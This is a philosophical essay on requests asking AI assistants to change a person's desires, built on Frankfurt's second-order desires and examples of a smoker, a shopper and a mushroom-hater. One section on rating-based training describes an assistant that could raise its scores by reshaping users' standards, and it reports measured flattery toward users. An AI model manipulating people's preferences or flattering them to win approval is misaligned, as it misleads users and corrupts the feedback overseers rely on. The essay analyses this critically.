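# Asking an AI to Change What You Want: Second-Order Desires and Requested Preference Change

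## Desires, desires about desires, and requests for help

A preference-change request is a person's explicit request that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, help change what they want or which of their wants they act on. For example, a smoker might write that she wants to stop craving cigarettes, a man who dislikes mushrooms might write that he wants to like them, and a shopper who regrets late-night purchases might ask for help resisting the next one.

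The smoker wants to lose a desire and the man with the mushrooms wants to gain one. The shopper may be happy to keep wanting new things, as long as this stops emptying his bank account. The mushroom case is based on a real person. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, from a sense of missing a whole cuisine.

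Requests like these are a small share of the personal advice that people commonly seek from chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users in the US had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that 38% of those had asked for advice on personal matters, or about 10% of all adult internet users. Neither survey separated requests for help with a desire from requests about other personal problems. Some people who wanted help with a desire may also be counted among the 20% in Pew's results who use chatbots for diet and fitness information.

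### What the words mean

In everyday speech, "desire" and "preference" mean nearly the same thing. Psychologists distinguish them, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). A desire has a single object, while a preference is a comparison between alternatives. The smoker desires a cigarette and prefers it to a stick of gum, but she may prefer a year without smoking to either.

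Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose ("revealed" preferences) or ask people what they want ("stated" preferences). The two can conflict, as when a smoker buys a pack every morning but says she would rather not. Neither source is reliable alone. People misreport what they want, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Observation has a more basic limit, shown in a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that Franklin and colleagues cite. Nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behavior alone without making assumptions about what counts as choosing well. The smoker's daily purchase could equally come from someone who loves smoking and chooses sensibly or someone who wants to stop and keeps failing.

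Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory on which to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A disposition need not lead to action, so a smoker on a nine-hour flight still desires a cigarette. The theory is too broad as stated, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, and it would be odd to conclude that she wants to. But it correctly allows that a person can keep a desire for a long time without acting on it, which matters later in this report.

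The vocabulary for desires about desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". His definitions, slightly adapted from Pomona College lecture notes, are as follows.

- A **first-order desire** is a desire for something other than a desire. The smoker wants a cigarette.
- A **second-order desire** is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. The smoker wants not to want cigarettes.
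- A **second-order volition** is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. The smoker wants her wish for healthy lungs to beat her wish for a cigarette when the two collide.

*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), a journal article on Frankfurt's theory, describes the step from a first-order desire to a second-order one as the step from "A wants to X" to "A wants to want to X". Economists and AI researchers tend to call a preference about one's own preferences a "meta-preference", which for the purposes of these requests is the same as a second-order desire.

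Frankfurt distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions, which concern whether a desire leads to action. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it or become someone who would. The shopper's wish is roughly the reverse. He can accept being tempted by a sale as long as he does not act on the temptation at midnight, so he has a second-order volition but no wish to be rid of the desire itself.

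Ashton and Franklin label the ways the two levels can disagree. A "guilty pleasure" is something you like but wish you did not, such as the smoker's cigarettes. A "guilty hatred" is a dislike you would rather not have, such as the other man's dislike of mushrooms. An assistant's developers should take seriously Ashton and Franklin's caution that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be free of it in future. Many people, for example, are embarrassed by the television they watch but intend to keep watching it.

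### Wanting to quit, wanting to want to quit, and asking

If the smoker types "help me quit", a reader would naturally infer that she wants to stop smoking, that she wants to have that desire (or not to have the craving that opposes it), and that she is asking for help. Any of these can be true without the others.

A smoker may want to stop smoking and have no view about her cravings. The philosopher Greenspan was a smoker for years and recalls no conflict about being a smoker as such, only about the smoking and its ill effects. Greenspan would have been content to give up the habit and keep the desire, had that been just as easy. Greenspan also points out that "wanting to quit" is ambiguous. It can mean a first-order desire to stop putting cigarettes in one's mouth, or a second-order volition that the desire to smoke should not prevail. Neither amounts to wanting the craving gone, and Greenspan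 thinks readers of Frankfurt often fail to distinguish these.

A smoker may want to want to quit without actually wanting to quit. For example, a woman of sixty may enjoy every cigarette, know the mortality figures, and be troubled that they don't make her want to stop. She wishes they did. A plan with a quit date and a list of distractions is useless to her, because it is meant to help her reach a goal she does not yet have.

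She may also ask without having either wish, because her husband is reading over her shoulder, her insurer gives a discount to people who complete a program, or she is curious about what the assistant will write. Or she may have both wishes and ask nobody, because she is ashamed or wants to manage alone. An assistant that tried to change her craving in that case would be acting on a guess, even if the guess were right.

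So the smoker's message is rather patchy evidence of what she wants, because it doesn't show which of her desires she minds having. Asking whether she would be content to go on craving cigarettes for years, if she never smoked another, would clear up a good deal. Greenspan's recollection suggests that some smokers would say yes at once, though the smoker who wrote that she wants to stop *craving* cigarettes presumably would not.

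### Conduct, surroundings and desire

The answer to that question affects whether an assistant should try to change what the person does, the surroundings in which they choose, or the desire itself. The options for each of the three people are roughly as follows.

| | Conduct | Surroundings | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | A plan for getting through the ten minutes after a craving starts | No cigarettes in the house, and a walk to work that avoids the shop | Exercises meant to make cigarettes less appealing |
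| Man who dislikes mushrooms | Eating them politely when a host serves them | A weekly vegetable box with mushrooms in it | Small tastings in dishes he already loves, in the hope of coming to enjoy them |
| Shopper | A rule to wait a day before paying | No saved card details and no sale emails | Talking through what he hopes each purchase will bring, until the pull weakens |

The simple theory of desire gives a rough way to tell the last two columns apart, by restoring the original surroundings and seeing whether the old behavior returns. If the shopper restores his saved card and is buying lamps again within the week, the assistant had changed only his surroundings. If he no longer cares about lamps, something in him has changed.

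In practice, the things in these columns affect each other. Franklin and colleagues propose a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behavior, capability (a person's skills, including willpower and knowledge) and choice architecture (the physical and social environment in which people act). In their diagram, preference shapes behavior, and behavior also shapes preference because people often come to like what they find themselves doing. Surroundings affect preference directly, as does capability, since people on average prefer activities they find easy. A man who eats mushrooms out of politeness every Friday may end up enjoying them, whether or not anyone intended it.

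Franklin and colleagues use this point against a standard defense of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices by rearranging how options appear. Defenders argue that nudges only influence behavior and leave every option open. If behavior feeds back into preference, that defense is incomplete, because the nudge may also be changing what people want. Similarly, an assistant that agrees to help only with conduct cannot promise that a year of waiting periods will leave the shopper's tastes unchanged. The distinction between changing conduct and changing desires is still worth keeping because it identifies what the person agreed to and what would count as success, though it is a difference in aims more than in effects.

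Unlike the other changes, a change of desire also leaves the person with no wish to object to it. The shopper can complain the next day if he dislikes having to retype his card number, but the other man won't mind liking mushrooms once he likes them. His satisfaction shows that the change worked. It doesn't show whether he should have wanted the change or whether the assistant should have made it, since he would be satisfied either way.

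### Why training on ratings makes this harder

Developers train AI assistants largely on what satisfies people. They first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a second model that scores answers. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the gap is one point (1 divided by 1 + e⁻¹). The developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher. AI systems now do some of the grading. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude produced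 two answers to each invented request for relationship advice, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

A problem arises when an assistant is adjusted according to ratings and can also change the person who gives them. It can raise its score by giving the shopper better help by his current standards, or by changing those standards so that he rates the same help, or worse help, more highly. An assistant that reliably left shoppers feeling fine about their midnight purchases might get excellent ratings from them. Nobody has to intend this, because the adjustment favors whatever raises the score. A nicotine patch may also change what its wearer wants, as intended, but it isn't adjusted each time a wearer reports being pleased.

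Ashton and Franklin make this argument about recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a person sees next. A recommender trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, including by making them more predictable. Several research groups have shown the effect in simulation. It is hard to detect from outside because the data can look much the same whatever caused a recommender's predictions to improve. The recommender may have learned about its users, they may have changed on their own, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

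How far this applies to chat assistants depends on who rates the answers and when. A paid rater who compares two answers for a minute is unlikely to change much in that time. Someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for months, and whose approval or continued use feeds back into training, is much closer to the recommender's user. The direct evidence about assistants concerns a milder fault, excessive agreement or praise. Anthropic's automated check found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The company's examples of what Claude should avoid include telling someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself". That serves the shopper badly, but it encourages an impulse he already had. Anthropic says it cannot measure from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

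### The person's own wish

An assistant that declined all such requests would not be neutral. Ashton and Franklin count it as a bad outcome when a system prevents people from changing their current preferences to the ones they would like to have. A smoker who asks for help and is refused still has her craving, and the tobacco company has no similar reluctance to influence what she wants.

Does a person's own wish make it legitimate to change what they want, and does it still do so if the wish is mistaken, if the person withdraws it, or if the assistant caused it? The smoker wants her craving gone, so an assistant that helps her is doing what she asked. The view that her wish is enough owes much of its appeal to Frankfurt's theory, which ties a person's freedom to having the will they want. But the shopper's wish to spend less may come from an anxious thriftiness that makes him miserable,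 in which case his late-night purchases are healthier than his wish to stop them. The smoker may write at eleven at night that she has changed her mind and the assistant should forget the whole thing. And the man with the mushrooms may never have minded his dislike until an assistant kept bringing it up over several weeks of suggesting recipes.

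## Why wanting to want something might justify the change

In his 1971 article, Frankfurt was explaining what separates persons from other creatures, not how to help people change. His answer was that persons care which of their desires move them to act. Other animals have desires, and some may deliberate, but Frankfurt thought they don't evaluate their own motives. Watson reprinted the article in *Free Will* (1982) alongside "Free Agency", his own critical reply from 1975, and much of the later debate goes back to these two papers.

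### The therapist and the three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" narrowly, to mean the desire that gets you to act. A smoker may want both a cigarette and healthy lungs, but if she lights up, the desire for the cigarette was her will.

In his 1971 article, Frankfurt adds that the doctor who wants only to feel his patients' craving might sensibly make sure he cannot get the drug. If someone gave him the drug today, it might satisfy no desire he has, since he does not yet have the craving he wants. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are different, because you cannot coherently want a desire to be the one that moves you unless you already have it.

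The smoker who already wants to quit can have a second-order volition that this desire should determine what they do. The woman of sixty who enjoys every cigarette but wishes she wanted to stop cannot have one yet, and neither can the man who dislikes mushrooms. Both want a desire they lack and would be glad to act on it if they had it, and Frankfurt's two categories don't quite cover that combination. An argument built on second-order volitions therefore best fits requests from people who, like the first smoker, already have the desire they want to act on.

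Frankfurt next imagines two drug addicts with the same physical addiction, who both always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the second desire to determine what he does. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from his desire for the drug, so he can say that the force moving him to take it is not his.

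The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires prevails, because he never asks which one he would rather act on. He may still be clever, plan at length how to get the drug, and even have a conflicting desire to refrain. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults act wantonly some of the time.

Frankfurt later adds the willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

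Frankfurt uses these characters to explain free will. You have freedom of action if you can do what you want, and by analogy you have freedom of the will if you can have the will you want. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will, and so does the wanton, because there is no will that he wants. The willing addict lacks it too. He has the will he wants, but the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Frankfurt still says that this addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

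### From the wish to a reason for helping

The smoker who asks for help resembles the unwilling addict, though her case is milder. The argument for helping her goes roughly as follows.

1. Her second-order volition, that the desire to quit should win, speaks for her.
2. A craving that wins anyway is in some sense alien to her.
3. Help that brings her will into line with her volition therefore makes her freer.
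4. Since she has asked for that help, an assistant may legitimately give it.

Although Frankfurt never made this argument, Stump (1988) makes a closely related one in the philosophy of religion. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump asks how God could make someone morally better without turning the person into a puppet. Her example is Patricius, a Christian who beats his wife. He believes this is wrong and wants not to want it, but in a rage he does it again. He despairs of controlling himself and prays for God to change his will. Stump argues that if God does so, God establishes Patricius's freedom of will, because Patricius now has the will he wanted but lacked before.

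Stump distinguishes this from a case in which scientists put a device in a man's brain that makes him want to stay in a room. The scientists are an external obstacle to his having the will he wants. Another man wants to leave the room to teach his class, but superstition keeps him from passing under a black cat asleep above the door. His obstacle is internal, and an assistant that talked him out of his superstition would be removing that obstacle at his request, much as God does for Patricius.

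Augustine prayed for sexual continence with the private reservation "But not yet", and Stump thinks that even God would have gone against what Augustine wanted by granting it at once. God may strengthen a person's better desires only as far as the prayer warrants, so the change will usually be slow. Someone with conflicting second-order desires is in a worse position. If the smoker wants to lose her craving and also wants to keep it, because smoking breaks are where she sees her friends, then on Stump's account her will is unfree whichever desire prevails.

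God would know about the friends and about any "not yet". An assistant has only what she types, so it would need to ask. Patricius can also assume that God wishes him well, but that is a larger assumption to make about a company's product.

### Does the wish speak for her?

Watson, replying to Frankfurt, objects to the first step because a second-order desire is simply another desire. The smoker's wish about her craving adds a competing desire but gives none of her desires authority over the rest. She might be a wanton one level up, with several wishes about her craving and no concern for which of them prevails. If a third-order desire is supposed to settle that, the same question arises about it, and so on without end.

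Frankfurt anticipated this regress in the 1971 article, conceding that little besides common sense and fatigue stops someone from forming ever higher desires. His solution is what he calls a decisive commitment. For example, a man might want, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise. Watson thought this reply was lame. Anyone can refuse to go further at any level, and the refusal doesn't explain why that level is the right one. And if commitment is what matters, the smoker could commit herself to not smoking without needing a desire about a desire.

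Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes two of Frankfurt's later answers to the regress. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum. She can always repeat the calculation, but once her results agree and she expects no different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. A person who stops in this way has decided what she really wants, and the decision makes the desire fully hers. In 1992 he argued that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that nothing in her mind as a whole inclines her to change how things stand. Since satisfaction is the absence of an inclination, it needs no further desire to support it, and the regress stops.

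Both answers have problems. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the 1988 account apparently no longer explains the will in terms of desires at all, and decisions can be inconsistent, as when someone decides for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The comparison with arithmetic fits a smoker who has thought about quitting from several sides and keeps reaching the same conclusion. But a sum has a correct answer no matter who adds it up, and it is less clear that the question of whether she should quit has one.

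Satisfaction has the opposite problem, because a person can be satisfied with a desire after giving up on changing it. A smoker who has failed to quit six times and no longer minds might count as satisfied with her craving. Frankfurt seems to accept this in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), where he says that people can make a desire their own through "weary resignation" as well as approval. Peeters objects that this fits badly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active.

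Stump tries to stop the regress of higher-order desires by arguing that a second-order desire comes from reasoning, well or badly and perhaps unconsciously, about whether a first-order desire is worth having. Asking whether the second-order desire is itself worth having usually just repeats that reasoning, so the levels end after two or three.

A second-order desire can be left over from beliefs the person no longer holds. A man raised as a Southern Baptist has left his religion and joined a sailing club where people drink beer after races. He sees no harm in the beer, but he still feels guilty and wishes he didn't want it, and he would like to lose that wish. The smoker's second-order desire could also be a leftover, perhaps from a mother who thought smoking was vulgar. In that case, an assistant that treated every second-order desire as the person's own judgment would be acting on her mother's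 view.

I think Watson is right that a desire gets no authority just from being second-order. The smoker's wish usually deserves weight for some other reason, such as the thought she has given it.

### What she values and what she plans

In his own proposal, Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking this would be at all good to do. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. She acts unfreely when what moves her to act departs from those values. On this view, the smoker normally starts by asking what to do. She judges that it would be better not to smoke, and because of that judgment she wants not to be moved by her craving.

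This doesn't automatically count against cigarettes. Watson observes that people value some activities only because they have the appetite for them, such as smoking a cigarette after a fine meal. Someone who has never craved tobacco can't see the point of it, but the smoker may consider it one of the pleasures of her life.

An assistant following Watson would therefore ask her, at a time when she isn't craving a cigarette, what place smoking has in the life she wants. Watson warns that a strong desire can affect people's judgment, so that they think something is worth having only while they want it. Upbringing can also mislead people. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may go on feeling that it is, long after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. "Smoking is disgusting" could be a judgment or the same sort of habit. Watson later became dissatisfied with this account because,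 as Stump explains, people's reasons for wanting to be a certain way can be poor and still be their own.

Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, holds, roughly, that you identify with a desire when you decide to treat it as a reason in your planning and then do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that people persist through time and their plans help to make them more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to think that a person supports a motive only if it fits her plans. A smoker treats her craving as a reason if she chooses a hotel because it has a smoking balcony, but as something to overcome if she has set a date to quit and told her sister.

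Applied to the smoker, the four views come out as follows.

| | What speaks for her | What an assistant would look for | How this could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | The desire she is committed to acting on | Whether she minds the craving winning, or only minds the cough | The wish may be a leftover from childhood |
| Frankfurt in 1992 | The state of mind she has no inclination to change | Whether she is still restless about smoking | Resignation can pass for contentment |
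| Watson | What she would defend as part of a good life | Her opinion of smoking at a time when she has no craving | She may recite what respectable people think |
| Bratman | The desires she treats as reasons when she plans | A quit date, a promise to her sister | A plan can outlast the reasons for it |

For most people who ask for help with quitting, these will point the same way. But suppose a woman of thirty-four has wished for years that she didn't crave cigarettes. Asked on a quiet afternoon, she says that smoking on the porch with her brother on Sundays is among the best parts of her week, and that she intends to stop completely when she tries for a baby, probably in two years. Going by her wish, an assistant would start on the craving now. Going by her values, it would help her cut down to Sundays. Her plan suggests preparing for a date two years away. I would tell her about all three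 and let her choose, partly because her choice is better evidence than any of the theories. (If she is putting the date off because quitting frightens her, that ought to come up too.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the strict versions of Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's accounts, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from or how well informed they are. Many philosophers reject this claim, and it would be hard to accept if the assistant had planted the wish.

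### Is the craving alien?

Frankfurt states the second step strongly in his later lectures. He calls a desire that a person rejects an outlaw, and says that if it wins anyway, it rules like a tyrant, without legitimate authority. In his view, merely having a desire doesn't give a person even a weak reason to satisfy it. It only gives her the problem of whether to accept the desire or try to get rid of it. His example is a father who loves his son and has a sudden impulse to kill him. Frankfurt says it would be preposterous to hold that the father has some reason to kill his son and merely has better reasons not to.

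Cravings for cigarettes are seldom like that. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One believes his desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing good in acting on them. The other has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but knows he is giving something up. Most smokers who want to quit are probably closer to the second man, since they would admit that they loved the cigarette after dinner.

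Disowning a desire may also be unhealthy. Peeters cites the philosopher David Velleman, who compares it to repression. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argues that trying to shut out the hatred made him ill, and that Frankfurt is prescribing the same thing. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire while fully aware of it. I think this is a reasonable answer to the charge of repression, but it doesn't answer Peeters's simpler point that a rejected desire still has to belong to someone, and that can only be the person who has it.

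An example from Stump supports the other side. She imagines a mother who loves her child but feels revulsion toward him because he looks like the man who raped her. One day she hits the child. Afterward she can tell herself that she loves him and lost control, or that the sad truth is she hates him. Stump thinks the choice will greatly affect their life together. A smoker who lapses has a similar choice, and "I slipped" probably serves her better than "I suppose I'm just a smoker".

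But she can say "I slipped" without believing that the craving belongs to somebody else. The argument for helping her requires only that she would rather not give in to it. An assistant that told her the craving wasn't really hers might never ask what she got from smoking. Frankfurt himself compares unwelcome impulses to bodily spasms, and a spasm can be a symptom of something deeper. If the craving is partly hers, then in losing it she may also lose something she values, such as the ten minutes outside with her colleagues, and she should hear about that before she starts.

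### "Only a happy chance"

A remark in Frankfurt's 1971 article seems to cause trouble for the third step. Frankfurt writes that people exercise freedom of the will when they make their will agree with their second-order volitions. He adds that someone without this freedom feels the lack of it when the two disagree, or when he realizes that their agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance".

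Suppose the smoker loses her taste for tobacco after a bad flu. She has the will she wanted, but by luck. Suppose instead that an assistant takes her through six weeks of exercises and the craving fades. That isn't luck, but because she had help, it isn't obviously her own doing either. Frankfurt's sentence mentions only those two possibilities.

Building on suggestions from Frankfurt, Stump states the requirement more exactly. A person must have her first-order volition because of her second-order volition, directly or indirectly, and her first-order volition would have been different if her second-order volition had been different. Because the connection can be indirect, she can have help. The flu fails this test because it would have taken away her taste for tobacco whatever she wished. The exercises pass if she started them because she wanted the craving gone, and if the assistant would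 have stopped or helped with something else had she wanted something else.

They fail if the assistant would have worked on her craving no matter what she typed, for instance because her insurer had set it up that way. Her request would then have made no difference. Two smokers could therefore have word-for-word the same conversations and the same result, but I think only the one whose request made a difference could call the result her own doing.

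The assistant's help also doesn't have to reduce the smoker's responsibility for the change. Frankfurt describes two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the light. He argues from this that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both might be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Similarly, the smoker can take full credit for quitting with help. If an assistant made her worse, its developer couldn't escape blame by pointing out that she had asked for the change.

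The willing addict also raises a problem for permanent changes. His will isn't free because his craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. If an assistant could permanently remove the smoker's craving, so that she couldn't get it back even if she later wanted it, she would have the will she wants but, by the same standard, wouldn't be free to have a different one. Hardly anyone would care about this with cigarettes, but it would matter a great deal if the change were to how much someone wants children. So an argument from freedom favors changes that the person could later undo.

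It is also unclear whether a person has this freedom before the change or only after it. *It's Easy Being Free* imagines a woman whose volitions conflict but who could reconcile them with enough therapy. If free will means being able to get the will you want, she may already have it, and so may a smoker who never opens the good AI assistant on her phone. If it means having that will, the woman needs the therapy first. The argument for helping is stronger on the second reading, because the help then gives someone a freedom she did not have.

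By 2004 Frankfurt no longer objected to luck as a source of free will. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* describes free will as "volitional unanimity", meaning that the desire that governs a person's action is the one she wants to govern it, and Frankfurt says blind chance could conceivably produce this. He also rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that they helped to cause them. He cares instead about whether a person takes responsibility for her traits now, wherever they came from. On this view, the smoker cured by flu is as free as anyone, and an assistant's help doesn't make a person less free.

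But if agreement among her desires is enough to make her free, her request doesn't matter either. An assistant that removed her craving on its developer's initiative, without asking her, would make her just as free. An assistant could also bring her desires into agreement by persuading her to stop minding that she smokes, and if it were trained on her ratings, this might be the easier way to please her.

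Under the 1971 requirement, her will must result from her volition, which deals with both problems. So anyone who thinks her request helps justify the change should keep this requirement that the change happen because she wanted it, even though Frankfurt seems to have abandoned it.

### Freedom to want the wrong thing

This still leaves the fourth step, from "it would make her freer" to "an assistant may do it". Frankfurt says in the 1971 article that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and on no moral basis. The willing addict might well ask for help in keeping his craving strong. His volition is as much his own as the smoker's is hers, and if the craving has begun to fade, restoring it would make his will match that volition again.

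Stump applies the reasoning to an extreme case, that of Joseph Goebbels, who told his own heart to be hard as he watched newsreel film of the devastation of Poland. Stump supposes that tiredness had begun to weaken Goebbels's resolve, and argues that if God had then hardened his heart, God would have been preserving his freedom of will. Stump defends this partly by claiming that Goebbels's conscience was so distorted that he would have become morally worse either way. Whatever its merits as theology, this would be a terrible policy for an assistant, because the Poles had a stake in whether Goebbels felt pity, and that stake mattered far more than his freedom of will.

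So I would weaken the fourth step. If a change would make someone freer and she has asked for it, an assistant has a good reason to help, but harm to her or to other people can outweigh that reason. In the smoker's case there is little harm to consider, because her quitting endangers nobody and she can start smoking again if she regrets it.

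## What a request permits an assistant to do

The argument for helping the smoker depends on her having asked, and her purchase history couldn't replace that request. An assistant that knew she had bought a pack of cigarettes every morning for eleven years could predict tomorrow's purchase with near certainty, but it would have learned only which of her desires she usually acts on.

### What clicks leave out

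Social media feeds raise the same problem for billions of people. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025), a philosophical article about feeds and authenticity, describes how they work. A platform removes posts that break its rules, narrows the rest to about 500 that might interest a given user, scores those by how engaging they are likely to be, and reorders the top results for variety.

Brown gives a simplified scoring rule, taken from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. A post's score is the probability that the user will like it, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time. The score is reduced if the post is probably clickbait, low-quality news or from a fake account. A 20% chance of a comment therefore adds as much as a 60% chance of a like, even if the comment would be angry.

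Brown imagines scrolling past one video and then stopping at another for twelve seconds. Brown may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or the video may just have been eye-catching, and Brown doesn't care whether more appear. Brown may also think such videos are a waste of time and prefer the kind just skipped, or something else entirely. Brown might even have watched out of loathing, or stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. The platform records the same twelve seconds in all six cases and will probably show Brown more videos like the second one.

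The example supports the claim that viewing time can't be used to tell whether people are happy with their tastes. This is weaker than Brown's conclusion that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires by design, since a feed may serve people who are happy with their tastes well enough. Only evidence can settle how many people are unhappy with theirs, and Brown cites a relevant experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Participants could set screen-time limits on their own phones that were hard to override. They weren't paid to use the limits, but 78% set ones that actually constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who join a study like this may worry about their phones more than most, but many of them clearly wanted to be moved by a different desire from the one they usually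 acted on.

Actions as well as words can show what a person endorses. Actions aimed at her own later choices, such as setting a limit, deleting an app or asking an assistant for help, are much better evidence of this than a click is. A request in words can also be more detailed, because the shopper can explain that he regrets the lamps but not the books.

The lack of a request is harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues, whom Brown cites, report that many users see no point in the controls platforms offer. Someone who has never pressed "see fewer posts like this" may be content with her feed, or may not expect the button to do anything.

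### Behavior as a reason to ask

Brown also argues that feeds can help people understand themselves. In one invented example, the feed of Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, fills with posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He starts to think about a side of himself that had faded from his daily life, and decides to explore it. Something similar happened to Ellie House, a BBC journalist, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending her stories and playlists about women who love women.

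But feeds don't show people why they are seeing a post, so people guess. Another of Brown's characters, Farah, considers herself a progressive Muslim and is annoyed to see posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She decides she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives, but she was shown the posts because of her neighborhood. The posts Hao sees could have the same cause if he lives in a gay district of San Francisco, though he at least already knew he was bisexual.

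An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can do better than this by showing its evidence. It might tell the shopper that he asked about returning things in five of their last eight conversations, and that he bought nearly all of those things after eleven at night. He can check that and reply that he was buying for a house move. If the assistant told him only that he seemed to be an impulsive shopper, he would be in Farah's position.

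The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people relying on an algorithm to learn what they believe and want, since that is up to them. Brown answers that Hao and House didn't do this. The recommendations led them to ask a question, which they answered themselves. It seems right for an assistant to use behavioral data this way too. A pattern in someone's purchases can be a good reason to ask whether he would like help, but a poor reason to start helping without asking.

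Asking may also produce a better answer than the person could have given unprompted. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple computer game was behaving respectfully, and the other nine decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. A chatbot collected each person's comments on a few examples, guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others and asked for their reactions. A language model then used the conversation to predict that person's judgments on 50 new cases. Its predictions were 9–12% more accurate than when the chatbot collected comments without the reflective discussion.

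This study is small, and it covers opinions about apples and cars, which people care about less than they care about smoking. The participants also judged the 50 cases after talking to the chatbot, so the discussion may have shaped their views as well as revealed them. That hardly matters for predicting their judgments, but it matters a great deal if an assistant asks someone about a desire and then treats the answer as permission to change it.

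### Why a guilty pleasure isn't a request

Ashton and Franklin's "guilty pleasure" and "guilty hatred" belong to a table with four cells. The columns show whether you like something, and the rows show whether you like that about yourself.

| | You like the thing | You dislike the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **You like having that attitude** | Righteous pleasure: you love running and are glad you do | Righteous hatred: you can't stand cigarette smoke and are pleased about it |
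| **You dislike having that attitude** | Guilty pleasure: you love cigarettes and wish you didn't | Guilty hatred: you can't stand exercise and wish you could |

The table describes how people feel about their present tastes, so the bottom row is not necessarily a list of people who need help. Ashton and Franklin use a separate term, "conative preference", for wanting to have some preference in the future.

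A literature professor who is embarrassed about loving romance novels could lose the taste, lose the embarrassment or keep both. If she mentions the embarrassment in passing while asking for something to read on holiday, and the assistant steers her toward *Middlemarch* without telling her, it has chosen one of these for her.

People in the top row may also want their tastes to change. A woman loves living by the sea and likes that about herself, but her husband's new job is 300 miles inland. She might well ask for help minding the move less, because she would be giving up something she values for something she values more. So a person's cell in the table doesn't settle whether she wants her taste to change, and an assistant has to find that out separately.

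Ashton and Franklin add that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how they change. The man who wants to like mushrooms may be happy to try small tastings but furious to learn that his wife has been hiding mushrooms in his lasagna, even if he now likes them as a result. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user should ask before going ahead. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains without predicting how it will affect them. An assistant could give a similar warning before asking the smoker to picture herself in a hospital bed.

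### Aim, means, extent and duration

A request to change a preference has to make clear both its aim and its means. The *aim* is the change the person wants, which may be to lose a craving, to stop acting on it or to stop feeling bad about it. The *means* are the methods the person accepts.

The *extent* is how far the change should go and how much of the person's life it should affect. The man with the mushrooms may only want to eat a risotto at a friend's house without dread. Franklin and colleagues warn in a footnote that a weak second-order desire should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If someone hates opera but faintly wishes he liked it, a few recordings would be in proportion to his wish, unlike a season ticket.

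The *duration* is how long the change should last and how long the assistant should keep working on it. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little, who studies how people take on traits for the sake of a project. He often gives the example of an introverted professor who acts like an extravert in order to teach well. This professor might like help enjoying a crowded lecture hall during term without wanting to become someone who is bored by a quiet summer. Duration also matters for small requests, such as reminders. Someone who asked in January for a daily message about the gym may have forgotten the request by May, so the assistant could set a date when the messages stop unless he renews them. He could also withdraw the request earlier, which raises other difficulties.

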